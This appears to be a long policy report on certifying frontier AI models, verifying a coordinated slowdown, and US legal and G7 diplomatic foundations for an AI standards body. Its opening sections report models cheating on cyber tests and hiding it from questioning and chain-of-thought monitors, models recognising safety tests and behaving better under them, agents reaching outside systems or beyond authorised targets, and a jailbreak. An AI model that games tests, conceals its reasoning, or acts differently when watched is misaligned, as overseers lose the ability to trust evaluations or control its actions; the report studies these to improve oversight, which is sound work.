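METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol was not unusual. AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests and found that every model it examined had tried it. AISI defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Of the five models whose rates The Decoder reports, GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 14.1% of 475 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8% of its runs. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some attempts.

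Asking the models didn't help much, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Nor could AISI rely on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. This weakens Hassabis's proposal that developers should keep a model's reasoning readable for humans. Readable reasoning is still worth having, but a clean record doesn't prove that the model followed the rules. For published results, AISI's staff check the records by hand, and they believe that no model has got away with cheating in those. AISI's *Incident Report* also describes models reaching outside systems during tests, so the tester needs secure facilities too.

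Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model may also look safer than it is if it notices a safety test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this noticing "evaluation awareness", and it is now common. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness in a study by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

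A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models. They built a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, and checked whether it could separate test questions from ordinary user conversations. At the best point in the network, it scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The probe's reading for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

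It is much less certain that awareness changes what models do. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* compares six models from four labs on prompts labelled as tests and prompts labelled as ordinary use. The models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often on the test prompts, and the difference remained statistically significant for five of the six after correction for multiple comparisons. This is consistent with awareness changing behaviour, but the two sets of prompts may also differ in other ways that lead to refusals.

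Experiments that intervene inside a model give better evidence of cause. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* explains that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associates with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour under test therefore seems to have depended on suspecting that the situation was staged.

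Other researchers have edited the chain of thought instead, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises their conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

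One possible explanation is that a model can still recognise a test after any mention of it is removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in behaviour remained, at 7% in their main model and 65% in a smaller one. Because the researchers had trained this habit into the models, the experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them, but not that this is common. Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), also found that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act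 on it seem to vary separately.

There is strong evidence that frontier models often recognise when they are being tested, and moderate evidence that this sometimes makes them look safer. The effect varies so much between models that the body would have to measure it for each one, rather than subtract a fixed amount from every safety score.

### What could a certificate claim?

A certificate for Heron could reasonably state that a named version, in a named harness and with its safeguards on, gave skilled attackers two usable answers in two weeks. That result wouldn't show that Heron is safe, because these attackers may only have had too little time or skill, whereas 12 usable answers prove that attackers can get dangerous help from the model. A model that held back because it recognised the test would also produce a low number. Claims about good intentions, such as that Heron won't deceive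 its users, are therefore weaker than claims about what the testers extracted.

The certificate would also need an expiry rule. Astra's two sets of scores came from the same model with different software around it, so a developer could greatly increase what a certified model can do without retraining it. A new way of storing the model's reasoning might matter more than many changes to the model itself, so the body would have to decide which changes to the model or its software required a retest.

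Some tests will produce no usable result. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment (whether it reliably does what people intend) because the model mentioned being under evaluation too often for the results to be reliable. Hassabis's plan doesn't provide for inconclusive results. In the mandatory stage, they would have to count as either a pass or a failure, and the companies and the public would probably disagree about which.

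Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning they can examine and alter a model's internal workings. They could then repeat the kind of experiment Anthropic ran on Sonnet 4.5 and see whether a model behaves worse once it no longer suspects it is being tested. Labs guard these internals closely because anyone who stole them could copy the model. The body's own security would therefore affect how much access labs gave it, and so how much it could certify.

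Even with this access, a test before launch covers only part of the risk. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, which it says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule out. To rule it out, outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems, which would also let them examine models that never go on sale.

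Held-out tests matter here as well. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and had an interest in the result, so the body would want to try Astra on similar tasks that the company had never seen.

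### How could anyone check a slowdown?

Before Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown, the labs would have to agree on what would trigger it, what they would have to stop doing, and how the body would verify that they had stopped.

The labs might agree to slow down once a test shows that any model can carry out a month-long research project without help. But GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have been above or below a 100-hour threshold depending on how METR counted cheating, and with billions of dollars at stake the labs would argue for the count that suited them. An incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, might be an easier trigger to agree on, although by then the harm may have happened. The body would also have to hear about the incident, and METR learned of incidents inside OpenAI because the company chose to share them.

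Limits on computing power are the most developed measure of compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, explains that an agreement can cap either the total number of calculations (FLOP) or the number per second (FLOP/s), and must specify which types of chip to track. The EU's AI Act also uses total FLOP, but to decide which models have extra duties.

The inspectors' work depends on whether the agreement caps the total calculations used to train a model or the speed of a cluster. Suppose the labs agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, does 10²⁰ per second and would reach the cap in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. With a cap on the total, inspectors have to watch smaller clusters for months and notice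 if a developer splits one training run into several. A cap on speed lets them ignore small clusters, but it also restricts large ones used only to answer customers' questions.

Either cap would also slow progress less as training methods improved. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, took about a fiftieth of that but scores slightly higher on Epoch's index, at 149.7 against 147.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap and Epoch calls its figure for Grok speculative, but a cap of 10²⁶ calculations would have stopped the older model and allowed the newer one. The body would have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would restrict more companies.

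To check compliance, inspectors first need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central registry where owners would record their AI chips and where each one is located, and which would be updated at each sale. It also considers using new firmware and better security to make chips that can run finished models but are of no use for training new ones. If this worked, a lab could stop training during a slowdown and still serve its customers.

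Finding out what a chip is doing is harder, since the same data centre can train a new model one week and run an old one the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would go much further than Hassabis's slowdown, would require continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. According to the draft, these checks would probably need some combination of human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on the chips. If these couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. Inspectors can verify fairly easily that a chip has no power, but a company that switched off its chips would lose the income from the models they ran.

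Most of these systems exist only as designs. The draft treaty assigns its technical body to develop better monitoring, and *How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. It also leaves out consumer graphics chips, so it doesn't show whether someone could break a limit by using enough of them.

To check a slowdown among a handful of American labs, Hassabis's body might only need to put auditors inside each company, give them access to the computing records and compare these with the data centres' electricity use. Labs in other countries would be much harder to check, because the body would need their governments' permission to enter. Those governments could later withdraw permission, and a country that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns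 that such agreements are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

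## Does the United States have the legal and institutional base to lead?

Inspectors inside the United States wouldn't need a foreign government's permission, but Congress would have to authorise most of what Hassabis wants them to do. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers in general to give a frontier model to a tester before release. The federal government has a small testing office, promises from six companies and a task force that is still preparing its report. By contrast, FINRA, which both Hassabis and OpenAI take as their model, operates under a statute that is almost ninety years old.

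### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit company whose authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended by the Maloney Act of 1938. In 1938 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, was four years old and would have had to grow enormously to police the thousands of dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges. The Maloney Act instead let those dealers form associations that registered with the SEC and disciplined their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939 and merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to become FINRA.

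Membership was voluntary at first, but the association could forbid its members to give outsiders better prices than the general public got, which cut outsiders off from much of the trade. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983 for nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public. Hassabis's plan also moves from voluntary to compulsory, but it has no similar penalty for staying out during the voluntary stage. A lab that joined then would get a prestigious label but might launch later, while its competitors could carry on as before.

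FINRA cannot make binding rules alone. It files each proposed rule with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and can reject it. The SEC can also change existing rules on its own initiative. Members pay for the system through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. If a firm breaks a rule, a FINRA panel can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Expulsion is a severe penalty because most firms can't legally do business with the public without membership.

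An AI body has very little of this today:

| | FINRA | AI arrangements in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public | Voluntary; six companies have signed the Accord |
| **Rules** | Binding, under SEC control | Companies agree on standards among themselves |
| **Supervisor** | The SEC, with powers set by statute | A temporary task force without statutory powers over labs |
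| **Money** | Fees from members | About $10 million a year of public money for CAISI |
| **Discipline** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No penalties under the Accord |
| **Appeals** | To the SEC, then the courts | No procedure |

Money is probably the easiest gap to fill, since the labs could afford a budget many times larger than CAISI's. Finding a government supervisor is harder, because the supervisor would need enough expertise to tell an industry-funded board that its threshold was too high, and the legal power to change it.

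### Could the courts reject a FINRA for AI?

Even FINRA's powers are being challenged in court. In 2023 it moved to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that it accused of violating an earlier disciplinary order. Alpine sued, arguing that a private company was exercising government power without enough government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed FINRA to continue its proceedings but barred it from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, ruling that Alpine would probably win on that point. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, which kept that ruling in place and left the wider claims to the lower courts.

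The ruling was preliminary and narrow, but it concerns the power that an AI body would need most. If the board refused Heron a pass in the mandatory stage, Heron's maker would lose the American market, much as an expelled broker does. A court might therefore want a federal agency to review the refusal before it took effect. But it might also distinguish the two cases, because Alpine was already in business and Heron would not yet be on sale. Congress could avoid the question by having the board recommend a decision and an agency make it, although this would lengthen a process that the labs want to keep short.

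Alpine also claims that FINRA's decision-makers hold so much government power that the president must have more control over their appointment and removal. The appeals court didn't settle this. If Alpine eventually won, the president might be able to remove the independent experts on Hassabis's board at will, which would defeat much of the purpose of choosing independent people.

Horse racing offers a more recent test of the same design. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. An appeals court objected in 2022 that the FTC could not rewrite the authority's rules, and Congress changed the law within weeks. In 2024 the same court objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the scheme. In June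 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company does the calculations but the federal regulator keeps control. It then told the lower courts to reconsider the horse racing cases.

These cases don't rule out a private AI body, but they suggest that the law should let a public agency rewrite the body's rules and review its penalties, preferably before the penalties take effect. Hassabis's "federal oversight" would have to be at least that strong.

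### What Washington has done in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the official text appeared on 5 June. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of a broader version. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days of review, and industry representatives objected that this would delay their products.

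The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes government access to models voluntary. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners, chosen with the government's help, get early access to strengthen cybersecurity. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although several accounts describe them as a wait before public release. If Heron's maker gave the government access on 1 March, selected partners might receive the model on 31 March and the public some time later.

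The order's framework is also limited to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking could therefore fall outside the framework. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The classified threshold is an awkward basis for international leadership, because allies would find it hard to adopt a standard they may not be allowed to see.

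The order bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for a compulsory licence or pre-release approval, but it doesn't stop Congress from requiring either. It binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to develop the tests and design the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

A White House official said that the agencies finished their framework for testing AI models' hacking ability by the deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Labs can decline to take part. The White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders couldn't judge how demanding the tests were.

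The Accord of 29 September covers more risks but is even less formal. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and to prevent the models from hacking into systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, as would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

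The companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord doesn't prescribe a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the Accord also includes no penalties and no duty to publish the audit results. If an auditor found that Heron's safeguards failed for business customers, the public and foreign governments might not learn of it. The Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

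Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that his post didn't specify its powers and that nothing released by the next day gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that when the Force first met on 15 October, the White House said it had formally established the group for 120 days. Its report is therefore due by about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, or 12 February if they began with the meeting.

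Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on carrying out the Accord. Other committees cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Force's charter also calls for examining whether the law should require labs to report security breaches, according to media accounts summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A reporting duty would be a modest but useful start, since any later supervisor would need to know about incidents that a company might prefer to keep private. But the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

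On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) quotes from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies have committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist. The commitment on board meetings is worded more weakly than the one on auditors, but a company would face no stated penalty for missing either date.

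| Measure | Duty on the government | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive order, 2 June** | Agencies had to develop tests and a framework | None |
| **Testing framework, August** | Agencies run the process for labs that take part | None, unless a lab accepts conditions by contract |
| **Accord, 29 September** | None | Public promises without penalties |
| **Super Intelligence Force, 4 October** | Officials must report after 120 days | None |
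| **Meeting of 3 December** | None | Dates for carrying out the Accord, without penalties |

The promises may still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. If Heron's maker advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could bring a case. It would have more trouble with a promise to maintain "robust" controls, because the company and the FTC could reasonably disagree about what that means. The Accord's legal force would therefore depend largely on what each company then tells its customers.

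### What Congress could add

No statute establishes CAISI. The Commerce Department set it up under existing powers, so a future administration could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills that would have established an AI testing centre at NIST in law, but neither bill passed into law. Such a law would make the office more dependable for foreign partners, even if it added no power over companies.

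A bipartisan discussion draft from early June 2026 would go beyond the testing office by creating a federal framework for AI governance and temporarily overriding some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). States have passed some of the few binding American rules written for frontier models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Congress suspended state rules before a federal body had equivalent powers, the United States would temporarily have fewer enforceable duties to offer as an international standard.

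The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to Hassabis's mandatory stage. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and ban the deployment of advanced models whose developers didn't take part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The permanent rules on what happens after a bad result would come in a later plan for Congress.

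The November midterm elections decided who will control both houses from January 2027. NDTV reports that AI was a volatile issue in the campaign, partly because of opposition to data centres and their electricity use. The majority in each house can choose which bills get a hearing and call company executives to testify. Any bill the current Congress doesn't pass, including Hawley and Blumenthal's, will lapse in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

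Trump can also veto new bills until his term ends in January 2029. He has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. A more realistic route for a small measure, such as a permanent basis for CAISI, may be the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

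The government could restrict some foreign AI without a new statute. The Commerce Department has powers to block technology from countries it designates as foreign adversaries, and it used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. It might use them against a Chinese AI service that refused testing. Blocking published model weights would be harder, because the underlying law protects the exchange of "informational materials", and judges relied on that protection in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The powers also wouldn't reach an ordinary American or French lab, so Washington couldn't use them to set the same condition for market access on every lab.

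### A body run by the labs

The labs could start without Congress. In September, OpenAI confirmed a plan for a self-regulatory body with Anthropic and Google, but its statement doesn't show that the organisation exists, with members, staff and rules. The Accord's signatories separately promised regular meetings on standards, but those don't amount to a standing body either.

Such a body could get its power from contracts in which each lab agreed to submit its models, pay fees and accept fines. A French or Canadian lab could sign the same contract, so the body could have international members without a treaty. But a lab that disliked a decision could leave when its contract allowed and keep its American customers, which an expelled broker cannot do.

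The American nuclear industry shows how a private body can have more influence than this. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It inspects and rates their plants, and the ratings go to the heads of the companies and affect what they pay for insurance. A federal regulator can also shut a plant that breaks the rules. AI customers and insurers could similarly demand a pass from the labs' body. This would give Heron's maker a financial reason to cooperate, but nobody in the federal government could yet do what the nuclear regulator does.

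### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab is free to delay its own model, but an agreement among rival labs to delay their models looks like competitors restricting supply. The Justice Department, the FTC or a state could sue, as could customers and competitors, who can claim three times their losses.

Good intentions may not protect the labs from antitrust law. An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Informal support from the White House wouldn't protect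 them either, since the Court ruled in 1940 that such approval from officials did not excuse oil companies that had conspired to raise prices.

Shared safety tests are much easier to defend under antitrust law than a coordinated pause. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a product standard against its harm to competition. A rule against releasing models that fail a published test resembles such a standard, while a three-month pause for every lab, whatever its results, resembles a limit on output. Safety tests can still lead to antitrust liability if competitors control them. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards society liable after volunteers, one of them from a dominant manufacturer, used its name to cast doubt on a rival's boiler safety device. A start-up would likely cite that case if Google's staff helped to fail its model.

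Congress could solve most of this with an explicit antitrust exemption for agreements that a federal agency supervises. The securities industry already has some protection of this kind. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that investors couldn't bring an antitrust case over the way banks sold new shares, partly because the SEC actively supervised that activity. A 2004 law limits the damages standards bodies face if they notify the government, but it requires open procedures and a balance of interests, and it doesn't protect participating companies.

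The president may also already have a tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The government has mostly used it to increase or share out production, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less. The attorney general would also have to find that no less restrictive agreement would work.

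Any American antitrust exemption would cover only US law. The European Union and Britain apply their own competition laws to agreements that affect their markets, so an agreement among the leading labs to slow down would need legal protection there too.

### Is self-policing enough?

The administration argues that the companies know their systems best and that new rules would slow the United States down while China continued. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, argues in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing. He still wants outside checks on what the companies say. Independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and enforce existing law. Clayton has told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

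This approach is faster than passing a law. The six companies accepted outside audits after one meeting at the White House, while a statute could take years, and the tests it described might be out of date by the time it passed. The Accord also includes Meta and xAI, which OpenAI didn't name among its partners in the labs' own body.

Critics doubt that existing laws suit AI. Legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* warn that Congress didn't write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The main anti-hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If Heron broke into a hospital's network during a test without anyone at the company intending it, prosecutors would struggle to show whose intention counted. Product-liability law can compensate victims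 afterwards, but it gives no official the right to examine Heron beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force lacks congressional authorisation and a durable strategy, according to Hindustan Times.

On the evidence so far, the critics have the better argument about enforcement. Under Kupor's plan, officials would need access to company records to verify compliance, and neither the Accord nor the June order gives them a right to that access. Prosecutors and the FTC can demand documents in an investigation, but they usually need some reason to open one, and the audit results that might give them a reason can stay secret.

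Clayton, a former SEC chair, points to how financial regulators developed risk models with the industry. Those regulators could already punish the firms involved. The SEC tried a voluntary version from 2004, when five large investment banks agreed to let it supervise their whole groups, partly to satisfy European rules. The banks could withdraw at any time. The SEC closed the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns had nearly collapsed and Lehman Brothers had failed. Christopher Cox, then its chairman, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

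## What have the United States and its G7 partners agreed or refused so far?

As of early December 2026, governments have discussed American leadership on AI at length but agreed to very little in writing. The United States has joined its G7 partners in recognising that AI carries risks and in ordering studies of its effects on finance and jobs, but it has declined to join them in a group that would test frontier models and share incident reports.

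The G7 is a forum of seven wealthy democracies: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The European Union also takes part. It has no charter or permanent staff, and a joint statement needs every member's consent. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027.

The United States and Britain had already refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that more than 60 governments, including China, signed at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). At the summit, Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's "excessive regulation" of the technology.

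### Private briefings and a small concession

In the months before he published his plan on 14 July 2026, Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials, according to Axios. He described the administration's response as "very positive" and said the other lab leaders agreed in general terms that the industry needed to move in this direction. Axios reports no European reaction and quotes no official who attended a briefing.

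The content of these talks is also unclear, though they presumably covered the same standards body as his essay. Encouragement in a private meeting doesn't commit the administration to the plan, which it had not adopted by early December.

French officials were meanwhile working through the G7, whose digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. The ministers agreed that AI systems can present "certain risks" and that malicious actors can misuse them, and they promised an innovation-friendly response. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) reports that Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, said France had wanted the group to recognise the need to discuss AI safety and had obtained this from the United States. She said the Americans had not accepted even that at the start of the negotiations. Less than three weeks later, the company heads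 were asking the US government to lead the world's work on standards.

### The June export-control order

On 12 June, five days before the G7 leaders met the company heads, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the government cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said it didn't believe the jailbreak justified the controls.

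The government's letter barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic said it would have had to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. An online service can estimate which country a user is in, but it usually can't determine the user's nationality. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States, which may be why the letter referred to nationality rather than location. Customers in Frankfurt and Chicago lost access to Fable at the same time, and allied governments had no advance notice.

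Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department ran until about the end of June. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios, and agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in early July, after further negotiations and testing with the department. Within a month, the US government had influenced the release of two companies' best models, even though Congress has not yet authorised compulsory testing.

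European leaders objected more to how Washington had acted than to the idea of controlling dangerous models. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy US AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly. She asked for access, arguing that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems.

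Access to these models matters for security as well as business. Anthropic built Mythos to find flaws in software so that defenders could repair them. A European bank that loses access to such a model has a harder time finding flaws in its own software, while an attacker may be using a similar model.

Some Europeans blamed Trump, but Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, said Anthropic had pushed Washington into acting by advertising how good its models were at finding vulnerabilities (The National, 2026).

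The episode strengthened the case for European alternatives. Earlier in June, the Commission had announced plans for large computing centres, which it calls "gigafactories", and laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. Macron said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. Critics quoted by Reuters consider Europe years behind its American rivals, so these plans offer little protection in the near term. For now, a European government that wants the best available model has to rely on an American company and on the US government's permission.

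### A scheme for "trusted partners"

The order led the G7 to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme as a way round it. The scheme would let selected foreign partners, which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models to build stronger cyber defences, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Macron led the talks and had discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

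Whether the trusted partners are countries or companies would make a large practical difference. If France were a partner, the French government could presumably decide which French hospitals, banks and agencies used the model. If the partners were individual companies, the US government or the developer could approve one French bank and reject its competitor, and the French government would have no say. Choosing individual companies would also resemble the early access for partners in Trump's executive order of 2 June.

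Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but the reports show only that leaders discussed the scheme, and it is unclear whether it was ever set up. The Europeans' requests also produced no public guarantee at the summit. Anthropic's models returned about two weeks later, which eased the immediate pressure, but Washington kept the power to cut off access again.

### What happened at the Évian lunch

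The leaders met about a dozen technology executives at a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June. Trump brought Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The guests included American developers and the heads of smaller AI companies from France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Britain, Japan and India.

Several speeches are at least partly public. Altman told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to labs like his and asked for an international forum on testing. He also said that OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law, according to Axios' *New global order*. That was a polite reminder that the company couldn't promise access against Washington's wishes. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body. Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". He also wanted them to cooperate on structured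 access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China, according to one of the unnamed people who described the lunch to CNBC.

The most important claim about the lunch also comes from unnamed sources, two people familiar with the talks. According to The Next Web, they told CNBC that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI rules. Carney's office didn't immediately respond to CNBC. Chris Lehane of OpenAI went further, saying on the record that the non-American leaders acknowledged that the United States "certainly could play the lead role" in setting up standards. But his company had proposed the idea and had an interest in describing it as popular. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, thought the consensus was simply that "we need something", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge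 AI* (2026).

Even if Carney did agree, "lead" could mean hosting a body, chairing it or controlling it. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates national authorities and cannot impose rules on its members. If the official's account is right, Carney was probably imagining a forum with an American chair in which other governments kept their powers. A leader could easily agree to that without accepting Hassabis's plan for an American institution that controls entry to the American market.

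The lunch produced no commitments, but the leaders separately signed a joint statement pledging closer coordination on advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. They also called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). This work is useful because a model that finds flaws in banking software could cause trouble in many countries at once. But the statement did not make anyone responsible for testing models before release.

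The G7 Research Group (2026), which tracks the forum's promises, gave a more favourable assessment. It argued that the substance of Évian's digital commitments made up for their smaller share of the total, and noted that AI company heads had joined a working session with G7 leaders for the first time. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, sees a difficulty with this format, because the companies were asking for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules.

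### Opposite directions in September

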